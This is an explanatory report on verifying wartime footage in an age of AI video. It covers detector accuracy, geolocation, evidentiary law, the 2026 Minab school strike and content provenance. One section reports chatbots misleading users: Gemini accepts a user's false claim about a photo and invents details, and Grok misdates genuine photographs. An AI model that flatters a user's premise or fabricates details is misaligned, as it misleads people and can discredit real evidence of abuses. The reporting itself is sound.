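For still images, commercial tools can do well. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a study of political deepfakes, reports 91% accuracy and a false alarm rate of 2.56% for a tool from the company Incode. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026) compared 36 tools on 100 deliberately difficult images. Commercial services typically did best, followed by general-purpose vision-language models and then free detectors. But some tools ranked images well by suspicion and still gave poor verdicts, because their makers had set the cutoff for "fake" in the wrong place. Accuracy alone would be misleading on this test, because a tool that called every image fake would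 be right about 79 of the 100.

Fake video is harder to detect. None of the 18 detectors in Liu and colleagues' study caught more than 15% of the fakes when their cutoffs were set to flag only 1% of real videos as fake. Results varied widely at the preset cutoffs that most detectors come with.

| Who or what judged the videos | Fakes caught | Real videos wrongly called fake |
|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 11.9% | 0.5% |
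| Ivy-xDetector | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Skyra-RL | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| D3 | 73.9% | 43.9% |
| SPLIT | 80.6% | 68.4% |
| FIRE | 100% | 100% |
| People (22 videos only) | 44.5% | 33.1% |

WaveRep is about 24 times as likely to flag a fake video as a real one, so its alarms deserve attention. But it misses 88% of fakes, so a clean result raises the odds that a video is genuine by a factor of only 1.13. When a newsroom reports that such a detector "found no sign of AI", readers learn almost nothing about whether the video is real.

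Liu and colleagues simulated the reposting and tested only detectors that anyone can download, and the best commercial video detectors may do better. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with different videos in a second benchmark, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They took the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises and had nine generators continue the scene. They then imitated what happens to clips online by converting them to another format, halving their resolution, cutting them to eight frames per second and adding a fake news logo. Detectors trained specifically to spot AI video caught an average of 46% of the fakes before this treatment and 1.4% after it.

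The detector Skyra-RL appeared to do well on fakes that had fooled people, but its result depended on the time labels attached to the frames. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on fake videos) was 74.5%, where guessing gives 50%. When Liang and colleagues replaced the time labels with plain frame numbers, it fell to 53.7%, so a vendor who had not run this test could have advertised the higher figure in good faith.

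### People do little better

In Liang and colleagues' study, twenty reviewers judged videos without knowing which generator, if any, had made them. They judged fakes correctly about 60% of the time. For Seedance 2.0, the hardest generator to detect, they were right only 41% of the time and called the fakes real 52% of the time. In 633 cases, all five reviewers who judged a fake accepted it as genuine. When asked for a simple verdict on those 633 videos, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified about a third as fake.

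Errors on genuine footage matter at least as much for accountability. Reviewers called real crisis videos AI-generated in 22.8% of their judgements. In Liu and colleagues' smaller test, 212 students and 13 AI specialists did so about a third of the time, and the specialists were no better overall than the students. People in such experiments may be more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed, because they know they are looking for fakes and about nine in ten of Liang and colleagues' videos were fake. But they also had no accused government urging them to be suspicious.

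Trained analysts do better when they can check sources beyond the footage itself. Chandra and colleagues estimated that professional forensic analysts are at least 90% accurate. They based this on how rarely their own labellers disagreed, although two people can agree on a wrong answer. Still, the labellers could search for the original video and read fact-checkers' findings, which reviewers in the other two studies could not do.

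### When a test discredits real evidence

WITNESS's rapid response force has seen detection tools fail on material from the field. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) groups these failures into five kinds.

Some tools could not analyse a leaked recording in which a former Cambodian prime minister allegedly ordered an assassination, because they did not support Khmer. Results for a video of a Ghanaian politician were uncertain, partly because of compression and the speaker's darker skin. Analysts could report only low confidence in their results for a walkie-talkie recording said to capture military leaders in Sudan ordering attacks on civilians, because the detectors had never been trained on that kind of audio.

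In Mexico, public tools gave conflicting answers about a picture of President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo, although more advanced tools settled the question. In Ukraine, tools also gave conflicting answers about an image of a wounded soldier that pro-Russian accounts were sharing, and analysts had to trace related accounts and similar pictures by hand. The fifth failure was a politician's false claim rather than a detector's mistake. A candidate for vice-president of Ghana dismissed a real video of himself making promises as a deepfake, although it showed the event from several angles, with a large crowd and a sign language interpreter.

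The Sudanese case may do the most harm to accountability. Recordings of orders are among the few kinds of evidence that can connect a commander to a killing, and they are often bad audio in a language for which developers have little training data. In *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, WITNESS announced its proposed criteria for judging detectors on such material. It has also worked with Microsoft and Northwestern University on a test collection of more than 50,000 generated images, videos and audio files, described in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025).

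Many people ask a chatbot instead. Staff at WITNESS tried this for the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*. When shown an AI-generated video labelled as security footage from the Gaza border, ChatGPT suggested two real crossings where it might have been filmed. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral. When the user said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and added invented details.

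Chatbots can discredit genuine pictures in the same way. During protests in Los Angeles in 2025, the San Francisco Chronicle published photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor. Grok, the chatbot on X, misidentified them as pictures from Afghanistan in 2021. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the photographs as old could then quote Grok, although a reverse image search would have exposed the error. The person who challenged the authenticity of the Niloofar Square photographs also quoted two chatbots. A user who first tells a chatbot that a picture is fake may well get the answer they want.

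Publishing a fake that a detector missed can do great harm, but investigators will normally have made other checks by then. A false alarm may persuade them to drop a genuine video before making any other checks. A detector's output therefore seems more useful for deciding which videos need closer examination than as a verdict.

### Checking the scene against the world

Most of the evidence that a video is genuine comes from outside the file. In geolocation, an investigator lists the fixed features in the picture, such as a minaret, a bend in the road or a row of pylons, then finds a place on a map or satellite image where they would all line up the same way from the camera's position. One matching feature proves little, but five that line up from a single viewpoint are unlikely to be a coincidence.

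Locating footage becomes difficult if the army has destroyed the landmarks. Hamilton and Okeowo describe how the Myanmar military bulldozed Rohingya villages and sometimes built bases on the land. Google Maps often used the government's place names rather than the villagers'. Some archivists could not find the villages where they were born, so people who remembered the sites went there and sent back coordinates.

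Shadows help to establish the time. The sun's height above the horizon, $\alpha$, follows from any upright object whose height and shadow an investigator can measure:

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\text{height}}{\text{length of shadow}}$$

Astronomy then connects that angle to the place, the date and the hour:

$$\sin\alpha = \sin\varphi\,\sin\delta + \cos\varphi\,\cos\delta\,\cos H$$

Here $\varphi$ is the latitude, $\delta$ is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead on that date, and $H$ is the time from solar noon, expressed as an angle at 15 degrees per hour. If a 2 m signpost in Tehran casts a 3.46 m shadow at the spring equinox, the sun is 30 degrees high and $H$ is 52 degrees, or about three hours and 28 minutes. The solar time is therefore about 8:32 or 15:28, and the direction of the shadow shows which. If the investigator measures the shadow as 10% too short, the answer will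 be wrong by about 15 minutes. The investigator cannot use shadows to tell March from September, because the sun follows the same path at both equinoxes.

Investigators also compare the weather in the footage with weather records, search for the earliest upload, and look for footage of the same event filmed by someone else. AI-generated video has weakened some of these checks much more than others.

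| Check | What it can show | How a forger can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | Where the scene is | Start from a real photograph of the place |
| Shadows | Roughly when someone filmed it | Use a photograph taken at the right hour |
| Weather | Whether the claimed date is possible | Look up the weather and ask for it |
| Earliest upload | The date by which the footage existed, and whether it is an old clip with a new caption | Make a new fake, which has no older copy |
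| Independent footage | That people saw the event from several positions | Generate several views, which must agree with one another |
| Satellite images and physical traces | That the event left marks on the ground | Wait until the marks are public, then copy them |

Liang and colleagues made every fake in their main test by having a generator continue a real photograph. A geolocator would have found the right street in many of them because the starting photograph showed it. The visible details of a place are now weaker evidence that the events in a video happened there than they were when a forger needed a film crew.

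A match between a video and a satellite image is stronger evidence when the video appeared first. If a video posted an hour after an explosion shows a crater beside a blue gate, and a satellite image released two days later shows the same crater, a forger would have had to guess where the crater was. Investigators therefore have good reason to record when a video was first uploaded, even if the upload does not identify who filmed it.

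Investigators should check separately whether an event happened and whether the footage of it is genuine, as a video from Tehran shows. In June 2025, Iranian state media released what looked like security camera footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street. Open-source investigators geolocated the buildings, matched the scene to other verified footage, and declared the video real. Specialists in AI detection found local blurring and motorcycles that reacted oddly to the blast, and suspected that someone had altered it. Nobody disputed that the strike happened, but the disagreement about the video remained unresolved. WITNESS's staff also say that Israel's video of its strike on Evin Prison in Tehran, which major newsrooms had accepted, was a fabricated recording of a real attack.

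If a video of a strike is disputed, a court could still accept that the strike happened based on other footage, satellite images and hospital records. It would need much more before relying on that video for a detail that appears nowhere else, such as a soldier standing in a doorway.

Genuine footage can also fail to settle who was responsible. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* recounts how teams of experienced visual investigators contradicted one another after an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital in October 2023, and several news organisations had to amend their work. The videos showed the fire and the casualties, but not who had fired whatever caused them. In the Lekki shootings in Nigeria, by contrast, CNN could use bullet casings from the scene as well as footage, and it linked the casings to weapons that the Nigerian army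 commonly uses.

Malachy Browne, who helped found the New York Times's visual investigations team, told the Reuters Institute that his team publishes its methods so that viewers can see how it reached its conclusions. He said the investigation of the killings in Bucha, Ukraine, had within months gathered enough evidence that a war crimes tribunal could potentially use it. A tribunal would still have to decide for itself what the evidence proves.

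### What a court asks

Lawyers separate three questions that people online tend to merge. Authentication means showing that evidence is what the party offering it says it is. Admissibility is whether the court may consider it at all. Weight is how much the judge or jury should rely on it after considering everything else.

When a video was posted anonymously online, such as on Telegram, a court can't question its source the way it can question a police photographer about where they stood and what they left out of the picture. Bellingcat and GLAN's *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* therefore prepares investigators to testify about how they found, stored and analysed the video. A defence lawyer can then argue that the search was biased, the file was altered or the contents are misleading.

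In England and Wales, evidence must first be relevant, and the judge may then exclude it if using it would make the trial unfair. The International Criminal Court admits evidence more readily, and most of the argument is about how much weight it deserves, though the judges can also exclude material if the prejudice it would cause outweighs its value as proof. The court may therefore admit a disputed video but give it very little weight.

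Courts also treat a video and its caption differently. Suppose someone posts a video of an explosion with the words "school full of children bombed today". The video may be evidence of an explosion, but the caption is hearsay, a statement by someone who is not in court to defend it. English courts generally exclude hearsay, and international courts treat it with caution. Investigators would have to show by other means that the building was a school and that children were inside.

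### A method that can survive cross-examination

The Berkeley Protocol gives investigators general principles, such as objectivity, competence and careful preservation. Following it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to admit evidence. Bellingcat and GLAN turned the protocol's principles into instructions for daily work.

Under their method, an investigator works on a dedicated, encrypted computer. A program called Hunchly records every page visited, and the investigator logs search terms, with the reason for any unusual one. When a relevant video turns up, the investigator looks for its earliest online copy and keeps any later copy that is longer or sharper. The archive organisation Mnemonic preserves the material, so the chain of custody does not depend on Bellingcat's own computers.

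The investigator must also look for evidence that would help the accused, such as fighters or a weapons store near a bombed building. The prosecution may have to disclose the search records to the defence, so a message in which two colleagues agreed to ignore an inconvenient video could badly damage the case. Written assessments avoid legal conclusions. They describe "a young male wearing jeans and a t-shirt" where a news report might say "civilian", because the court may have to decide whether he was legally a civilian.

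Search software can also skew which evidence an investigator finds. One investigator's new research account at first showed mostly mainstream news, such as the BBC's, and local Ukrainian and Russian posts appeared only after about a week of searching. A defence lawyer could argue that the algorithm selected the evidence. To address this, Bellingcat and GLAN search in several languages, use both neutral and partisan terms, and keep a log. An investigator who uses AI to rank Telegram posts would presumably also need to record the software's version and settings, and which posts nobody read.

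GLAN, Bellingcat and a project at Swansea University tested an earlier draft in the 2021 mock hearing, modelled on an English court. Lawyers challenged the admissibility of one piece of open-source evidence, and the organisers revised the method to address the weaknesses they found. One mock hearing about one item is a small test, and it took place before convincing AI video was cheap to make. The method is also slow and expensive. Bellingcat and GLAN say that it may not suit groups that need to process a lot of material quickly, and that evidence collected without it will not automatically be inadmissible.

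### Video at the International Criminal Court

The best-known use of social media video at the court did not lead to a trial. The prosecutor accused Mahmoud al-Werfalli, the Libyan commander in the execution videos, of killing 33 people, or ordering their deaths, in seven incidents in and around Benghazi. The videos helped secure the 2017 warrant. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed the crime, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021, before any defence lawyer could challenge the videos.

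Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, who helped to destroy historic shrines in Timbuktu, Mali, did appear before the court, and the prosecution had videos and satellite images of the destruction. He pleaded guilty in 2016, so his lawyers had no reason to dispute the images. These cases show that prosecutors can use such footage to build a case, but they are weak evidence of how judges would respond if a defendant insisted that AI had generated it.

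The European Court of Human Rights has come closer to ruling on a claim that evidence is fake. When Russia hinted that a photograph of its soldier might be a fake, the court wanted proof and did not get it. Yvonne McDermott Rees, a law professor who advised on Bellingcat and GLAN's method, is similarly calm in the podcast *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI?* (2026). She says the challenges are growing more complex, but manipulation "has always been around". She recorded the podcast with Anne Hausknecht, who works with TRUE, a research project on trust in user-generated evidence.

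### American rules for AI evidence

To authenticate a video in an American federal court, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If the video shows a shooting, testimony from a bystander who saw it and recognises the scene is often enough. The jury can still decide that the video is fake.

The committee that drafts the rules has considered two changes, one of which deals with deepfakes. It held that draft in reserve and did not publish it for comment in 2025. Under the draft, a party who says that AI fabricated the evidence would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A government lawyer could not trigger this tougher test merely by saying that deepfakes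 exist.

The committee did publish the other proposal, Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. It covers evidence that a party openly presents as a machine's output, such as a detector's report that a video is 96% likely to be fake. If no expert testifies about the output, the judge would have to hold it to the reliability standards for expert witnesses, which require, among other things, a sound method that suits the facts of the case. The rule could not take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court has to adopt it and Congress gets time to object.

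Both proposals would probably help people who film abuses. The deepfake draft would require the accused to support a claim that footage is fake, and Rule 707 would make it harder to support that claim with a score from an unreliable program. Given Liu and colleagues' results, few of the video detectors they tested should satisfy a careful judge if the disputed clip had been sent through WhatsApp several times. Rule 707 would also restrict a victim's lawyer who wanted to use a detector to prove that a video was genuine.

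### Must a witness now remove all doubt?

The criminal standard of proof applies to the guilt of the accused, and a court can meet it by combining several imperfect pieces of evidence. A judge might be only fairly confident in each of three videos and still be sure that soldiers shot villagers, if three people filmed independently and a satellite image shows graves. Hamilton and Okeowo therefore overstate the legal requirement when they warn that people who record abuses now have to prove their footage genuine beyond any conceivable doubt.

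The claim is closer to the truth for a single video with no corroboration, because doubt about whether the video is authentic may lead people to doubt that the accused is guilty. It also fairly describes arguments online, where no judge can demand evidence from the person making the accusation or declare the matter closed. Kouchari published his raw photographs of Niloofar Square and still expected his critics to reject them.

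Hamilton and Okeowo's more persuasive argument is that if human rights groups design every test to satisfy judges in The Hague, the skills and equipment needed to answer the accusation will stay with a few organisations in rich countries. The Lekki activists depended on CNN for both. Hamilton and Okeowo say that most communities need basic skills, such as reverse image searching, far more than advanced software. Some communities told them that polished AI reconstructions would only make people more suspicious.

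A protester who has to defend a video the next morning needs evidence that neighbours and local journalists can understand, such as a second recording from across the street. A prosecutor may not need the video for years, but will then want the original file, the search log and someone willing to testify. The protester can meet both needs by posting a compressed version and keeping the original on the phone, or a secure copy of it.

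## The Minab school strike, from attack to inquiry

Investigators of the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, soon had satellite images, videos from several people and photographs of missile parts, which together are harder to dispute than a single video. The accused state also has a free press and an elected legislature that can demand answers. If good evidence were enough to produce accountability, it should have done so here.

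The strike came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day, and parents were getting calls to pick up their children, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, taught girls and boys on separate floors, though news reports often called it a girls' school. The research group Forensic Architecture, working partly with Sky News, later put the first strikes at about 11:22. Nine strikes hit the area within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit. Middle East Eye reported that a second missile killed survivors who had taken shelter.

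### Counting the dead

The first death tolls came from Iranian officials and state media, and AFP could not reach the site to check them. By 6 March state media had reported more than 165 dead, according to another AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, gave a figure of more than 168, according to UN News (2026). Rigot cites Iranian authorities for about 170 dead, including at least 110 schoolchildren, and Middle East Eye gave at least 175. IBTimes UK's *US Investigation Points to American Strike on an Iranian School* attributes a count of 168 children and 14 teachers to state media. That would make 182 dead, probably because someone mistook the total for the number of children.

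In April Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) similarly gives more than 150 dead, 120 of them children. The prosecutor's count is probably the best, because it is broken down and is lower than the figure Iran's government had been publicising. Early counts are also unreliable when an explosion has torn bodies apart. In July officials said that DNA tests had matched 62 recovered fragments to 32 pupils. State media had still not adopted the lower number by November, when Press TV's *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’ held in Tehran* (2026) gave 168.

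### Eleven days of claims and evidence

Iran blamed the United States and Israel on the day of the strike. On 1 March, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said it was looking into reports of civilian harm. Israeli and Iranian monarchist accounts claimed that a failed Iranian missile had hit the school, but the photograph they offered as proof came from Zanjan, in north-western Iran.

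On 4 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would not deliberately target a school. The same day, the top US military officer, General Dan Caine, said American forces had been striking along southern Iran. He presented a map that marked an area including Minab as a target in the first 100 hours, according to Prothom Alo's *US likely responsible for strike on Iran school*. Caine's account did not prove who had hit the school, but Israel denied any role, and its forces were concentrating on the north.

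AP reviewed satellite images from that day that showed most of the school in rubble. Planet's first delay in releasing images came two days later and did not yet cover Iran. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 10:23 on the morning of the strike in which the school and the neighbouring compound were still intact. The compound belonged to the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful part of Iran's armed forces. Missiles individually struck the school and 12 structures in the compound, Amnesty International (2026) found, so one stray Iranian missile could not have caused the damage.

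Older images suggested how the mistake might have happened. The school building had once stood inside the compound's perimeter, but a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. By the time of the strike, the school had its own website. Amnesty's image from December 2025 shows people in front of the building. Amnesty analysed more than 30 satellite images in total, according to JURIST's *Rights group demands accountability for US strike on Iran school* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs taken just after the strike or during the rescue, and called for a war crimes investigation.

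Two American officials then told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Central Command declined to comment. On 7 March President Donald Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation, according to ProPublica.

The next day Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Trump suggested that Iran might have them too, again without evidence.

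The video shows a missile landing beside the school but not the one that hit it, a gap that a defence lawyer would notice. Iran's state broadcaster also published photographs of missile fragments, including an antenna bearing the name of a Colorado manufacturer. The charity Action on Armed Violence linked the debris to a 2014 US Navy contract for 231 Tomahawks. But the accusing government had held the fragments, so their chain of custody was weak, and somebody could have brought them from another site. These doubts do not affect the satellite images or Caine's map, which together with the video made any explanation other than an American strike very unlikely.

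No published account describes AI as decisive in this work. People compared images and identified the missile, much as they had measured the piles of bodies at El Fasher.

On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. AP later reported that the military had evidence of its responsibility almost immediately. The outside investigators were therefore showing the public what the Pentagon largely knew already, and their work made Trump's denial hard to sustain.

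### The photograph of the graves

On 3 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Social media accounts run by overseas opponents of the Iranian government called it AI-generated. Some people asked chatbots, which wrongly attributed the picture to other disasters. There is no published account of an AI detector misjudging it.

Rigot reports that the photograph was later verified, citing a post by Malachy Browne of the New York Times. Investigators could also compare it with Human Rights Watch's map of Minab, which marks the Hermud cemetery, and with other pictures that show mourners at the burial site and bodies being lowered into the graves.

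The accusation that the photograph of the graves was fake came from Iranians who distrusted their own government, not from Washington, which might have been expected to make it and benefit from the liar's dividend. The accusation left grieving families to prove that their children were dead, but it did not weaken the attribution, because nobody had used the graves to work out who fired the missile. Trump's denial, like Cameroon's over the Zelevet video, included a claim that investigators could test, and the Tomahawk video contradicted it within a day.

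### Did AI choose the school?

American officials have confirmed that they used AI in the campaign, but not that it selected the school as a target. On 11 March, Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that advanced AI tools were processing large amounts of data for the operations. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, but the findings that might show whether it did remain unpublished.

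All the more specific details come from news reports, most of them based on unnamed officials. The New York Times wrote that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Futurism noted that officials told the newspaper the bombing was ultimately "human error". Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

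Other reports describe how the error went uncorrected. The school was on the target list, and officials thought it was an arms depot, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, which others missed partly because the military's systems did not exchange information. CNN reported in July that users had also ignored warnings from intelligence systems that the information was out of date.

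If CNN's account is right, this part of the failure was the opposite of automation bias, because people went ahead after the software had flagged a possible problem. That would not fully clear the technology. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September blamed overreliance on it, gaps in the information about the site, and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. A finding of "human error" is also convenient for an institution if it doesn't identify who made the error.

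We can only infer whether AI contributed by speeding up the campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is about one target every 86 seconds, and former officials told O'Connor that the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up. But planners can review a target list before a war starts, so each check could have taken longer than 86 seconds. If a proper check takes an hour, 25 analysts could get through 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. A shortage of analysts, or a decision not to wait for them, could therefore have mattered more than the software.

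Amnesty argues that AI magnifies the risk of failures like this one. That is plausible, because software can pass on an old label much faster than people can correct it, but it is a warning about the technology, not a finding about Minab. The state remains responsible even though it is uncertain which program first flagged the building, because officers produced the coordinates and American forces fired the missile.

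### Nine months without a published finding

The UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on the strike on 27 March, for which the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, recorded a statement (OHCHR, 2026). On 17 September the UN's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). It reached the same conclusion about a strike the same day as the Minab attack on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. The mission put the combined death toll at 178 or more (The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026).

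Anzalone writes that the United States intentionally targeted a school. The mission concluded more narrowly that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and that the attackers knew there was a substantial risk that it was civilian and acted recklessly. An officer can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. The distinction could decide a case at the International Criminal Court (ICC), where recklessness may not be enough to convict.

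The UN mission cannot prosecute anyone, and neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but the prosecutor could then investigate Iranian officials too. The report that accused the United States also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people. It is safer for President Masoud Pezeshkian to keep blaming the United States and Israel in speeches, as he did on 27 November in Press TV's *‘We will never forget’* (2026). The mission, however, attributed the strike to the United States.

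The inquiry moved slowly in Washington. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but by July it had released no results. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that a group of senators demanded the findings that month. By then Trump had stopped insisting that Iran was responsible. He said that "mistakes are made" and that he would accept the inquiry's conclusions. On 9 November Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, cited the strike in a resolution to impeach Hegseth. At that point the Pentagon still said its investigation was continuing, and it had not formally accepted responsibility.

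No discipline, criminal charge or American payment to the families had become public by then. Discipline may still follow, because the military inquiry is of a type that can lead to it. China, which had no part in the strike, pledged $200,000 through the Red Cross in March and described it partly as compensation.

The delay is unusual for a strike this notorious. The US military published a redacted version of its inquiry less than seven months after an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. It disciplined 16 people, though none faced criminal charges, and offered payments to victims' families.

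The Minab strike was attributed within days, but accountability then stalled at the last stage. More satellite images would add little now, because the missing facts are in records the Pentagon holds: who last reviewed the target, what warnings that person saw and who approved the strike. A congressional subpoena or a leak could bring out those records, and so could help the families more than a better detector would.

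Minab is a poor basis for generalising about how often evidence fails to bring consequences, or how much AI contributes to unlawful strikes. It received exceptional attention because so many children died, and it was unusually easy to solve. The sky was clear, only one side used that kind of missile, the Iranian government wanted the world to see the damage, and American officials talked to reporters. According to O'Connor, 13,000 targets were hit in the first month. If one in a thousand was a similar mistake, there were 13 such mistakes, and most have received far less scrutiny. A missile that killed one family at night in April, when Planet was withholding its images and Iran had cut the internet, might have left no public evidence.

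## Signing and labelling media at the source

If only one neighbour had filmed a strike like that, investigators would have had no second recording, and perhaps no sharp satellite image, to compare with the video. They would have had to rely on the file itself, and AI detectors do badly on files that people have reposted. C2PA, a technical standard also known as Content Credentials, offers another way to answer an accusation of fakery. A phone or camera attaches provenance, a signed record of a file's origin and editing history, from the moment of filming. AI companies are also marking the pictures and videos their programs generate. Those marks can expose a fake, but the lack of one doesn't show that a video is genuine, so a signature is much more help to a witness facing a false accusation.

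### From the phone to the viewer

Suppose a woman uses a phone that supports C2PA to film soldiers burning a house. When she stops recording, the phone calculates a hash of the video. It also writes short statements called assertions, which may cover the time, the model of phone, and whether a camera or an AI program produced the file. It links the hash and the assertions in a claim, then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the phone. The whole bundle, called a manifest, is normally stored inside the video file.

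Anyone can check the manifest with the matching public key. Viewing software makes two tests:

$$\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\ \text{claim},\ \text{signature}) = \text{true} \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(\text{video}) = h$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $h$ is the hash the phone recorded. The first test fails if someone has altered the claim or signed it with a different key. The second fails if someone has changed the video, even slightly. SHA-256, a common hash function, has about $10^{77}$ possible outputs, so a forger has no realistic chance of making a different video with the same hash.

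A public key doesn't identify its owner, so a company called a certificate authority issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to, say, a particular maker's phones. The viewing software carries one trust list of accepted authorities for signers and another for the services that supply timestamps (C2PA, 2025). If a signer's authority isn't on the signers' list, the software can still confirm that the file is intact, but viewers have no good reason to believe the name on the certificate.

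Phone clocks can be wrong, so the phone can also send a hash to an outside timestamp service, which signs it along with the time on its own clock. The service never receives the video. C2PA calls the result "proof of existence" because it shows that the file existed by that time. Investigators could use it to show the video predates the first public satellite images of the burned house, even if the woman is too frightened to post it for a year. In a blackout like Iran's, though, a phone can't reach the service. Unless the phone has a secure clock of its own, its timestamp will date from when the connection returned.

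If a newspaper later crops the video with software that supports the standard, the software checks the original and adds a second manifest, which records the crop and the result of the check and includes the first manifest. Readers can't repeat that check because the cropped file doesn't contain the original video, so they have to trust the newspaper's software. A court would want the original. If someone crops the video with an ordinary app, the hashes no longer match and the credential fails, even though the edit was innocent.

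### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with a certified key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photo or video of a staged execution. C2PA warns that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is true. The signature also does not cover a caption that somebody adds on Telegram.

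A signed record of time and place would still have helped refute the Cameroonian government's claim that the Zelevet killings happened in Mali. But a soldier who films a murder has good reason to turn signing off, and the RSF's videos had almost no metadata left after the outcry over El Fasher. Signatures will mostly help victims and bystanders, and investigators should expect to do without them where perpetrators film themselves, as at Zelevet and Tadamon.

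How far a signature can be trusted also depends on how well the device protects its key. In 2025 a flaw in the Nikon Z6 III camera made it possible to forge its credentials. According to imgkey's *C2PA Trust List*, the affected certificates were treated as untrusted until Nikon corrected the camera's software late that year. This was the right response, but it also left genuine pictures from the same cameras without proof of authenticity. A timestamp wouldn't have helped, because the flaw already existed when those pictures were taken.

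Microsoft helped to found C2PA, and its *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance. The camera would need a secure enclave, an isolated part of its hardware that holds the signing key where other software can't read it. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, certificates can reflect how secure the signing device is.

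Young and colleagues also expect advanced attackers, such as those working for nation states, to be able to undermine signatures, watermarks and fingerprints. They warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. Most users of Content Credentials will never face such attackers, but someone who films an army might. A valid credential should therefore count as strong evidence that a video is genuine, but not as proof, particularly if the government that benefits from the video also controlled the camera.

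### Marks on AI output

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to a picture or sound that people don't notice but a matching decoder can read. Unlike a manifest, it is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive some compression and editing. It often carries only an identification number, which software uses to look up a fuller record.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
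|---|---|---|
| Signed credential | Which certified device or program signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Very little, because most files never had one or have lost it |
| Invisible watermark | That a particular company's AI probably made or altered the file | That this company's mark is absent, though another company's AI may have made the file |
| Fingerprint lookup | That a similar file is in a database | That no similar file is in that database |

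Young and colleagues favour combining manifests with watermarks, so that if a platform strips out the manifest, the watermark can lead the viewer to a stored copy. They consider fingerprints too error-prone for this purpose, since two different pictures can match, but useful to a forensic analyst who checks each match by eye.

Watermarks work best against people who aren't trying hard to deceive, such as those who left Google's visible mark on synthetic videos of strikes during the 12-day war. A careful forger can choose a program that adds no marks, and some people run generators on their own computers, outside any company's control. Checking for watermarks is also inconvenient, because each company's decoder typically recognises only its own mark. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, looked for public detectors from thirteen companies. It found detectors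 from six and fooled all but one of them.

A watermark can discredit genuine evidence if people misunderstand it, as they could with the altered photograph of the pilot in Kuwait. A label that reads only "AI" doesn't show whether somebody invented the scene or sharpened a real photograph.

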